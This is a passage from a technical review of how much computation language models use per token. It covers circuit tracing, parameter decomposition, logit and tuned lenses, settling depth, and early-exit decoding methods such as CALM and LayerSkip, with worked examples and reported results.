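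Setting edges to zero probably makes the network look denser than it is, because it spoofs later layers in the way Li and Janson describe. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Kervadec and colleagues tried removing attention edges before the softmax, so that the remaining weights still summed to one, and got similar results. They have not tested replacing edges with their averages.

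Redundancy makes the size of a trace harder to interpret. If either of two paths is enough for a prediction, a search by magnitude may include both, while a method that removes edges one at a time will keep whichever it tests last. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed edges one at a time from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, with tokens drawn from four frequency bands. Rare tokens gave systematically larger sub-networks, much as rare words gave higher densities.

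But the sub-networks extracted for one band worked about as well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different sub-networks that did the same job. So a larger trace for a rare word may be partly a product of the search rather than a sign that the model does more computation for that word.

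Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing edge of a chosen component, instead of only the chosen edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports lower scores when the test removed edges instead of whole components. Kervadec and colleagues use the stricter test, keeping only the chosen edges, which partly explains why their traces have to be larger than many published circuits.

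Their texts are all short and in English. Each trace covers a single prediction, so it leaves out the keys and values that the last token stores for later tokens.

### Which weights an input needs

Heads, blocks and edges are units of the architecture, and a single weight matrix may serve many unrelated functions. *Parameter decomposition* is a way to find units in the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

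In later versions, each component is a matrix of the form u vᵀ, which turns an input x into (v · x) u. It reads the input along direction v and writes along direction u. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, is the sum of a component that reads and writes along (1, 0) and another that does so along (0, 1). If the matrix receives only inputs such as (3, 0) and (0, 3), each input needs one component. But the identity matrix is also the sum of two components that read and write along the diagonals, and then each input needs both. The number of components an input needs therefore depends on the decomposition, which is trained to make this number small.

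Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define a component's *causal importance* on an input as how much of the component must be kept to preserve the output. It is 0 if the component can be reduced by any amount without changing the output, and 1 if it must stay intact. A second network learns to estimate this value, and its estimate is g. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1, and penalizes changes in the output and high values of g.

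Random partial removal is a stricter test than the one for traces, which deletes everything outside the trace at once. If two components cancel each other, deleting both has no effect, so both would count as unnecessary under the trace test. Deleting only one changes the output, so both count as important under random partial removal.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried this only on toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended it to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and replaced some of the random multipliers with ones chosen to do the most damage. An average token needed 205 of the decomposition's 9,972 components in use, or 2.1 per cent. The number per layer ranged from 19 in the second to 92 in the last. Depending on which matrices they belong to, 205 components contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers,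 or 1 to 3 per cent of the model's 28 million weights outside the embeddings.

Those components do not fully reproduce the model. Using only them raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant components can also damage the output. A search for the most damaging removals produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because such a search can add up many tiny effects that would otherwise hardly ever coincide, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

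The count also depends on the data used for the decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) decomposed the same model for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 77 components. The same prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition. One reason the targeted count is lower is that components that always act together on the chosen prompts can merge into one, although other text would separate them.

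This kind of count is not yet possible for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single matrices in models as large as Qwen3-8B, but they fixed the average number of active components at 32 in advance, so their result can't show how many a token needs. When they applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method to a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, a language model did no better than chance at picking which of five examples did not belong to a component.

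Redundancy can make these counts too low, the opposite of its effect on a search by magnitude. The penalty on importance is smaller when a decomposition drops one of two mechanisms that do the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a token in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough, and the decomposition missed many of the components involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem when they decomposed the four-layer model for CSS, the language for styling web pages. A low count may therefore leave out mechanisms that the network runs and that would take over if the counted ones failed.

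## Measuring how many layers a prediction needs

Depth is easier to isolate than the size of a trace. The residual stream has the same dimension after every layer, so the output matrix can turn any intermediate state into a provisional prediction. If that prediction stops changing at an early layer for some tokens and at a late layer for others, those tokens may need different numbers of layers.

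### Reading a prediction partway through

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final steps to an earlier state. If h is a token's residual stream after some layer, W is the output matrix and norm is the final normalization step, then

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h)).

This is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

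Intermediate states need not be in the form that W was trained to decode, and in some models they clearly aren't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-Neo-2.7B on one text and found that decoding with W gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In two other models, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the last token of the input. Decoding with W also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities it gave differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. The same measure gives a difference of only 0.0068 bits between two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other.

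Their alternative, the *tuned lens*, first passes the state through a trained correction:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A h + b)).

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. Training adjusts them so that the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The target is the model's output and not the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model doesn't use.

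Suppose a model marks "Paris" in its early layers with a direction that W maps to "ball", and a later layer always converts this direction into the one for "Paris". The logit lens shows "ball" until the conversion, while the tuned lens shows "Paris" from the start because A has learned the conversion. The tuned lens detects when the stream contains enough information to predict the output by a simple calculation, and the logit lens detects when that information is ready for the output matrix. The tuned lens can therefore underestimate the number of layers a model needs, because it does some of the later layers' computation.

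Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens depends on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens, erased each one from the model's stream, and measured the change in the model's output. The directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

### From a trajectory to a settling depth

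Suppose a six-layer model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "the", "Paris" and "France", reads "The Eiffel Tower is in". To keep the arithmetic simple, the stream has three numbers, which are the logits of those tokens, and there is no normalization. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution in bits, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

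| After layer | Stream | "the" | "Paris" | "France" | Divergence from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 1) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (1, 2, 1) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 4 | (1, 2, 5) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 5 | (1, 5, 4) | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 6 | (0, 6, 3) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

"Paris" first becomes the top token after layer 3, is replaced by "France" after layer 4, and is the top token again from layer 5 onward. The *settling depth* is therefore 5. The distribution can still change after the top token settles. Here, the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.72 to 0.95 in the last layer.

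Some studies record a different layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) count a token as settled at the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5 or less. They present this as a strict definition, but it does not require the prediction to stay close to the final one in later layers. In the example, this definition gives layer 3, even though "France" becomes the top prediction in the next layer.

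The choice of lens can matter even more. Belrose and colleagues tested whether harder examples, meaning those a model learns later in training, also settle in later layers, using Pythia 12B and 11 multiple-choice tasks. The correlation was positive on every task with the tuned lens but negative on two with the logit lens. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that harder examples on QQP settle in earlier layers.

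### Which tokens settle early

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four dense models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. The models were continuing Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time after the first layer, compared with 33 per cent after the last. Almost 80 per cent of these first-layer predictions of frequent tokens had changed by the last layer, as had nearly all first-layer predictions of tokens outside the hundred most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

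The logit lens gives the opposite result for the same early layers, where it most often predicts tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. That group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a nearly arbitrary prediction will usually be one of them.

The tuned lens may have its own bias toward common words. If a state contained no information about the text, a lens trained to match the final output would do best by giving every token its overall frequency, so a common word would rank first. The early "guesses" may therefore come partly from the lens rather than the model. To test this, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in early layers. That makes a simple training bias unlikely,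 but it doesn't show that the model uses "the" as a draft which later layers revise. The early states do contain some information about the text, since about a fifth of the first-layer predictions of very frequent tokens match the final output, whereas "the" makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the corpus.

For each word the model finally predicted, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the earliest layer at which that word was the top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. The ordering was similar when they instead used the last layer at which a word became the top prediction. These results agree with the higher computation densities that Kervadec and colleagues found for rare words.

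The gap probably exaggerates the difference in computation, because a lens that starts from "the" on almost every text will be right from the first layer whenever the answer is "the". Measuring the last change instead of the first has the same problem, since a correct default never has to change. A fairer comparison would subtract the rate at which the lens shows "the" in the same layer when the final answer is something else.

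Comparing names and facts reduces the influence of common words. When the models correctly completed statements of fact, a one-token answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3-8B. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the averages were layers 27, 20 and 12 for the first, second and third tokens. This makes sense because each token narrows the possible continuations, as "York" does after "New". Answers that need several tokens may also be rarer names, which could explain part of the difference between short and long answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, though later tokens still generally appeared at earlier layers than the first.

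On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens by copying the residual stream from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into Pythia-6.9B while it was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the stream into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it into a later one. The switch came at about the depth the tuned lens had indicated. The two methods also matched well in GPT2-XL and Llama 2-7B, but not in Llama 3-8B, where the lens placed words such as "neutral" among the permitted answers.

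Predictions often settle later in newer models. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to measure settling depth in six models on nine prompts. The five dense models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, and two Qwen-based models and one Llama-based model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The sixth model, gpt-oss-20B, is a mixture of experts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 33 per cent of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, 85 per cent did, and the median token settled 87 per cent of the way through. The other four models were all between 50 and 85 per cent. In the dense models, the layers above the average settling layer hold only 7 to 24 per cent of the parameters, which limits how much stopping there could save.

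Llama 3.1 8B was the only model in the set without further training after pretraining, and on one prompt it fell into a loop, using just 45 different tokens in a run of 2,048. Looped text is easy to predict, so Llama's early settling may not be typical of the model. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily on at least one prompt and still settled latest. The sample included only one mixture-of-experts model, so the results can't show whether routing makes tokens settle later.

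### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models adapt their depth to the input, they should use more layers on a problem with more steps. Each layer can only build on the results of earlier ones, so a calculation that depends on a previous result has to happen in a later layer or at a later token.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for such an increase in dense Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They omitted one layer at all tokens up to some point in the answer and measured how much the computation at *later* tokens changed. If eₗ is the effect of omitting layer l, then

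depth score = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L).

In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. With the effects reversed, it is 3. A higher score means that the later layers matter more.

Csordás and colleagues compared scores across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of facts. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. In a second test, they replaced one token's stream at one layer with an average over many examples, to find the layer after which the answer no longer depends on that token. In a short arithmetic problem, the numbers for the later steps stopped affecting the answer at about the same layer as those for the first step. A model that worked through the steps in order would need the later numbers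 until a deeper layer. They conclude that the models apply the same depth of computation to every problem.

The depth score counts only effects on later tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second half of the layers had little effect on later tokens but was still important for the token being predicted. If a difficult answer needed extra computation in those layers, the score would hardly change.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared whole tasks and different kinds of training. (This is a different Hu from the author of *Dancing Tokens*.) *Effective depth* here means the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They located it in three ways:

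- *Sign change:* the layer where the outputs of the blocks stop pointing against the existing stream on average and start pointing along it.
- *Half divergence:* the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum.
- *Overlap:* the first layer where the top five tokens of the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

The table gives some of the results for dense Qwen 2.5 models. Each cell lists the effective depth on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), in that order. The reasoning versions are the same models after training on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

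| Model | Layers | Sign change | Half divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B base | 48 | 27, 30, 30 | 40, 40, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 14B reasoning | 48 | 26, 30, 30 | 40, 39, 41 | 44, 44, 44 |
| 32B base | 64 | 43, 46, 46 | 60, 57, 59 | 61, 59, 60 |
| 32B reasoning | 64 | 42, 42, 46 | 58, 55, 57 | 61, 58, 58 |

No reasoning model in the table has a greater effective depth than its base model on any task. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning training helps by making models write longer solutions, not by deepening the computation for each token. Judging by these measures, that seems right.

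The evidence on difficulty is less clear. By sign change, effective depth is three layers greater on mathematics than on HellaSwag in both base models, but in the 32-billion-parameter model the other two measures give a smaller depth on mathematics. The tasks also differ in subject and format, so neither result is strong evidence about difficulty. The measures in the table differ by up to 19 layers on the same model and task, and they can be erratic. In the smallest reasoning model, half divergence gives layers 20, 1 and 24 for the three tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the instability.

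Chen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that solutions were more often correct when they had a higher share of tokens whose predictions settled in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. The correlation averaged 0.687 over eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Most of these models are mixtures of experts, and the only dense one is DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

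This correlation doesn't show that harder problems use more layers. Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions into five groups by their share of late-settling tokens and correlated the groups' average accuracy with that share. Correlations between five averages tend to be high, and a group could score well because it contains easier questions. In the dense model, length predicted accuracy better than the share of late-settling tokens did. Shorter solutions were more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.94 over the four sets, compared with 0.80 for the share. The correlation also depends on the choice of divergence. In one test, replacing Jensen–Shannon with KL divergence changed it from 0.869 to −0.698.

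Their comparison of reasoning levels fits better with Hu and colleagues' explanation. Users can set GPT-OSS-120B to low, medium or high reasoning effort in its instructions, without changing the weights. At higher levels the model wrote longer solutions and got more answers right, but a smaller share of its tokens settled late.

### Family stories with 2 to 10 steps

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) designed a task that controls the number of steps more tightly. Each example is a short story about family relations. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a final sentence about Elizabeth's relation to Michael with the word "daughter". The stories chain together 2 to 10 relations and contain no irrelevant facts. Every answer is a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps.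 The researchers tested pretrained models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

Family words became readable with the logit lens about two-thirds of the way through every model. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, but in some of the largest, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose several layers earlier for short chains.

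Curth and colleagues also used *causal patching* to find out where information about a relation is at each layer. They ran the model on a story and on a copy with one relation changed, for example from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story again, but replaced the stream at one token and one layer with its value from the original story. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, then

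recovery = (D patched − D changed) / (D original − D changed),

with negative values counted as 0. If D is 4 on the original story, −2 on the changed story and 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that most of the information about it is still there. High recovery at the last token means that the information has arrived where the model makes its prediction. In the layers between, the information is on its way.

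In longer stories, the information began to leave the changed word at earlier layers. On average it also reached the last token earlier, which may leave more layers for working out the answer, but this second effect disappeared in stories with more varied relations. So pretrained models respond to the length of the chain, mostly by starting sooner rather than finishing later. The patching results come from at most 30 stories per setting, all chosen because changing the relation changed the model's answer.

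Fine-tuning made the adaptation clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by updating every weight or with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the attention blocks and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, and patching showed that both led the models to use more layers for longer chains. Only the fully fine-tuned models, especially the larger ones, also needed more layers on longer chains before the right answer was readable.

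The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 relations, while the LoRA models kept their language ability and handled the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which already uses its full depth on 10 relations has no layers left for 15, and that general language modelling takes up layers that a specialized model could use for reasoning.

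Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic. Judging by individual examples, those models used more depth for later steps. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect, which seems to conflict with Curth and colleagues' result. The difference may be due to gentler training in the Llama experiment, which used a learning rate ten times lower on a larger model.

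### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from treating token predictability and task difficulty as the same variable. Token predictability is how easily the next token follows from the text so far, and task difficulty is how much work the whole problem takes. Gupta and colleagues vary token predictability, while Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues vary task difficulty. Even the solution to a competition problem contains many easily predicted words, such as "the" and "therefore", and writing it out divides the hard part into steps that may each be easy. A model can therefore use very different depths for different tokens and still have the same average depth on easy and hard problems.

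Averaging can also hide a real effect. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, and 49 of them settle at layer 20 whether the problem is easy or hard. If the decisive token settles at layer 20 in the easy problem and layer 30 in the hard one, the average rises only from 20 to 20.2. Curth and colleagues make this objection to both earlier studies. The objection seems to apply less to Csordás and colleagues, who look for the largest effect at any later token, but their score has the blind spot for the token being predicted.

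The family stories avoid averaging but don't fully separate the number of steps from uncertainty. Pretrained models are also less accurate on longer chains, and probably less certain of their answers, so a late rise in accuracy could reflect uncertainty rather than extra steps. Comparing short and long chains on which the final prediction is equally confident would help distinguish these explanations.

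Being able to read an answer at some layer also doesn't mean the model has finished computing it. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that another token may overtake the one that leads at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. For example, on stories with 10 relations, the logit lens gave the right answer up to 50 per cent of the time in Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers, but the final layer did so only 10 per cent of the time, often predicting a blank line to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

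*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a related effect, measured with the tuned lens. Several dense models processed sequences from artificial random processes with known next-token probabilities. Predictions from the early and middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the final output was, so the later layers made the prediction worse. A late settling depth therefore doesn't show that the task needed the later layers.

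Settling depth measured with a lens on the last token can also miss computation done at earlier tokens. After fine-tuning, for example, Curth and colleagues' models began combining relations at the family words in the middle of a story, before they reached the question.

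## Testing whether a token can leave the network early

A late settling depth suggests that a token needs the deeper layers, but measuring it never takes those layers away. *Early exit* does. The model stops at an intermediate layer, and the provisional prediction there becomes the output. A test has four steps:

1. Choose an exit signal, a number available at each layer that should be high when the prediction is ready.
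2. Calibrate a threshold for the signal on sample texts, so that the damage stays below a chosen limit.
3. Generate new texts in which each token exits at the first layer where the signal reaches the threshold.
4. Compare the complete texts with the full model's, and with those of a model that stops at the same layer for every token.

Comparing against a fixed exit layer controls for whether tokens differ in how many layers they need. If stopping every token at layer 20 works as well as stopping at varying layers that average 20, the last layers may be dispensable, but the test gives no evidence that some tokens need them more than others.

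Testing on complete texts matters because a changed token becomes part of the input for every token after it. If an early exit produces the full model's token 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of matching the full model's answer throughout.

### Exiting when the model is confident

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), applied this procedure to a T5 model with eight decoder layers, which they had trained to predict the next token from every layer. They compared three signals:

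- the gap between the two highest probabilities at the current layer
- the cosine similarity between the states before and after the layer
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one

The probability gap generally allowed the earliest exits. Cosine similarity often did worse than stopping at a fixed layer, so an exit signal can vary from token to token without tracking how much computation each token requires.

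Skipping layers did not always reduce the arithmetic, because computing the probability gap requires multiplying by the whole output matrix at every layer. At one strict setting for news summaries, the average token used 5.73 of the eight layers but required about 2.3 times the usual decoder arithmetic. Generation was still an estimated 1.41 times faster, because the extra work can run in parallel with the next layer. *FlexEE* (2026) reduces the extra work by taking a short list of candidate tokens from one intermediate layer and scoring only those at later exits.

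CALM's statistical guarantee applies to whole texts. If D is the dissimilarity between the early-exit text and the full model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee is

P(average D ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where δ is the tolerated dissimilarity and ε the accepted risk that calibration picks a bad threshold. Calibration starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step. At each step it measures the average dissimilarity m on n sample prompts and computes, for m below δ,

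p = exp(−2n(δ − m)²).

It stops at the first threshold where p exceeds ε and keeps the one before. Suppose δ is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and m is 0.05. With 1,000 prompts, p is 0.007 and the threshold passes. With 500 prompts, p is 0.08 and it fails. (In practice Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula.)

The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample, and it covers only the average. An average of 0.05 could mean that every text changes slightly or that one text in twenty changes completely, so rare failures need a separate bound.

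### The gap an exit leaves in the KV cache

A token that exits after layer 20 of 32 leaves no keys and values in layers 21 to 32 for later tokens to attend to. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Resume the exited token when a later token needs its missing entries | Gives back most of the savings on long texts |
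| Decreasing exits | Never let a token go deeper than the one before it | A hard token late in the text cannot use the deeper layers |
| State copying | Compute the missing keys and values from the state at the exit | The entries are approximate |
| Masking | Hide the position from later tokens in the skipped layers | Tokens must exit later to preserve accuracy |

Copying a token's hidden state to the layers it skipped did little harm in CALM's T5 model. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's, so that only the copied states could change the text. The average token used 1.53 of eight layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When they instead copied the keys and values already computed at the exit layer, the score fell to 23.02, so each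 layer evidently has to apply its own key and value matrices. T5 is a favourable case, however, because a separate encoder processes the prompt in full and skipping layers affects only the generated tokens.

On Llama 3.2 1B with added exit layers, Shen and Zou estimate that token-by-token exit could make generation 3.3 times faster on school arithmetic, with a 6 per cent drop in accuracy, if filling the cache and deciding when to exit took no time. None of the four remedies came close to that speedup. Their own method sends an exiting token through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which fill the cache as they run, and makes generation 1.53 to 2.16 times faster. The token still goes through a less precise version of every remaining layer, so the result shows that those layers tolerate rounding, not that the token can skip them.

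Serving several users at once reduces the savings further, because some tokens in a batch may be ready to exit when others are not. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested rules for handling such batches. On a version of Llama 2 13B trained for early exit, waiting until every token was ready almost never led to an exit, while forcing an exit when most tokens were ready lost most of the accuracy.

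The share of tokens that exit early means little unless we also know the layer where they exit. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports that 98 to 99 per cent of generated tokens exit early from a 32-layer model, but all of these exits are at layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. The system also runs every layer during generation, whichever exit it chooses.

### Models trained to exit early

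Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for finishing a prediction early, and it trains the output matrix to decode only the last layer. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with one programming prompt. Llama 1 7B needed an average of 23.45 of its 32 layers per token, so even a perfect choice of exit layer would have skipped only about 27 per cent of the layers. Predicting the word "for" at the start of a loop took all 32 layers. For another token, "range" was the top prediction by layer 7, but the model switched to a different prediction between layers 22 and 26 before returning to it.

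LayerSkip omits layers at random during training, with a probability that rises from zero at the first layer to 10 or 20 per cent at the last. It also adds a loss for predictions from earlier layers, which all use the model's single output matrix. The table compares models before and after this further training, with every token stopping at the same layer. NaturalQuestions is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

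| Model | Layers run | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU (%) | NaturalQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4.32 | 46.0 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 | 1,900 | 38.9 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B with LayerSkip | 32 | 4.30 | 43.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama 2 7B with LayerSkip | 16 | 8.12 | 40.2 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 5.63 | 66.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 110,000 | 27.6 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B with LayerSkip | 32 | 5.38 | 60.5 | 27.5 |
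| Llama 3 8B with LayerSkip | 16 | 12.2 | 38.1 | 4.63 |

Multiple-choice scores make early exit look much safer than it is. When run with only half its layers, the unmodified Llama 2 7B kept most of its MMLU score but could answer almost no open-ended questions. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer is one token chosen from a few options, while an open-ended answer needs many tokens chosen from the whole vocabulary, and one error can lead to more.

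Llama 3 8B predicts text far worse than Llama 2 7B when both stop halfway, at layer 16 of 32. Its perplexity there is 110,000, close to that of guessing evenly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. Elhoushi and colleagues attribute the difference to longer pretraining. Training with LayerSkip lowers the figure to 12.2. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the model arranges its computation, not from ordinary text needing all 32 layers. Even with LayerSkip, exits at layer 16 correctly answer fewer than 5 per cent of open questions, and Llama 3's MMLU score at full depth falls by six points.

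In *Depth Exploration for LLM Decoding*, Yang, Sun and Xia (2026) found a similar effect in Llama 2 70B. The top token usually settled near the last layer in the standard model, but many tokens settled much earlier in the LayerSkip version.

Because early predictions are unreliable, LayerSkip normally uses them as drafts. The early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers then check them all at once, keeping those before the first error. This makes generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster, and the checking also fills the cache. But every token in the final text has gone through every layer. The speedup comes from checking tokens in parallel, and rejected drafts add computation.

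The choice of draft layer also affects how much computation a token takes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a token settles at layer 8 of 20. Drafting it at layer 15 uses seven more layers than necessary, while drafting it at layer 4 produces a rejected token and uses 24 layers, plus the work on any later drafts that depended on it.

### How much unmodified models can save

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured the potential for early exit in models not trained for it. They compared each layer with the last one by the cosine similarity of the hidden states, the cosine similarity of the logits, and the overlap between the ten most likely tokens. On Qwen3-8B, exits based on hidden states or top-ten overlap preserved accuracy but skipped very little. Logit similarity offered a usable tradeoff between speed and accuracy,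 so they based their main measure on it.

That measure, the *early-exit adaptability score*, combines similarity with the share of layers skipped. For an exit at layer ℓ of L,

A(ℓ) = S(ℓ)^α · ((L − ℓ)/L)^(1−α),

where S(ℓ) is the similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight on similarity. The model's score is the average of A(ℓ) over every layer except the last. For an exit at layer 24 of 32, the share skipped is 0.25. If S is 0.8 and the weights are equal, then

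A(24) = √(0.8 · 0.25) ≈ 0.45.

A score of 0.45 does not mean that the model can skip 45 per cent of its layers. Wei and colleagues do not state their value of α, but suppose the weights are equal and the rescaling is (1 + cosine)/2. A 32-layer model whose logits matched the final ones perfectly at every layer would then score only 0.67. A model whose intermediate logits had a cosine of zero with the final ones would score 0.47, even though those logits would be useless for exiting. The actual scores range from 0.35 to 0.59.

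Wei and colleagues' oracle test is easier to interpret. It runs the full model, finds the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final ones, and outputs that layer's top token. It recomputes the whole text at each step, so no cache entries are missing. For each model, they looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy to about five points.

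| Model | Score | MMLU, full → early (%) | Layers skipped (%) | GSM8K, full → early (%) | Layers skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 41 → 38 | 4.69 | 21 → 17 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 54 → 52 | 0.18 | 37 → 33 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24 → 24 | 0.00 | 53 → 53 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41 → 39 | 0.10 | 54 → 51 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout (mixture of experts) | 0.47 | 76 → 73 | 0.32 | 85 → 82 | 0.18 |
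| gpt-oss-20B (mixture of experts) | 0.59 | 74 → 69 | 7.26 | 61 → 57 | 4.48 |

The figures for skipped layers are percentages of the model's depth. Llama 2's 4.69 per cent means that a token skips 1.5 of the 32 layers on average. Llama 3 skips almost no layers, since its 0.18 per cent is about one layer for every 17 tokens.

The accuracy figures are rough. Each comes from 100 questions, so the permitted loss is about five answers, and the same questions were used to choose the threshold. With all its layers, Qwen2-7B answered 24 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, which is no better than guessing among four options, so its MMLU result is hard to interpret. The score is also a poor guide to the savings, since Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B have nearly the same score, but on MMLU the oracle skipped 47 times as much of Llama 2.

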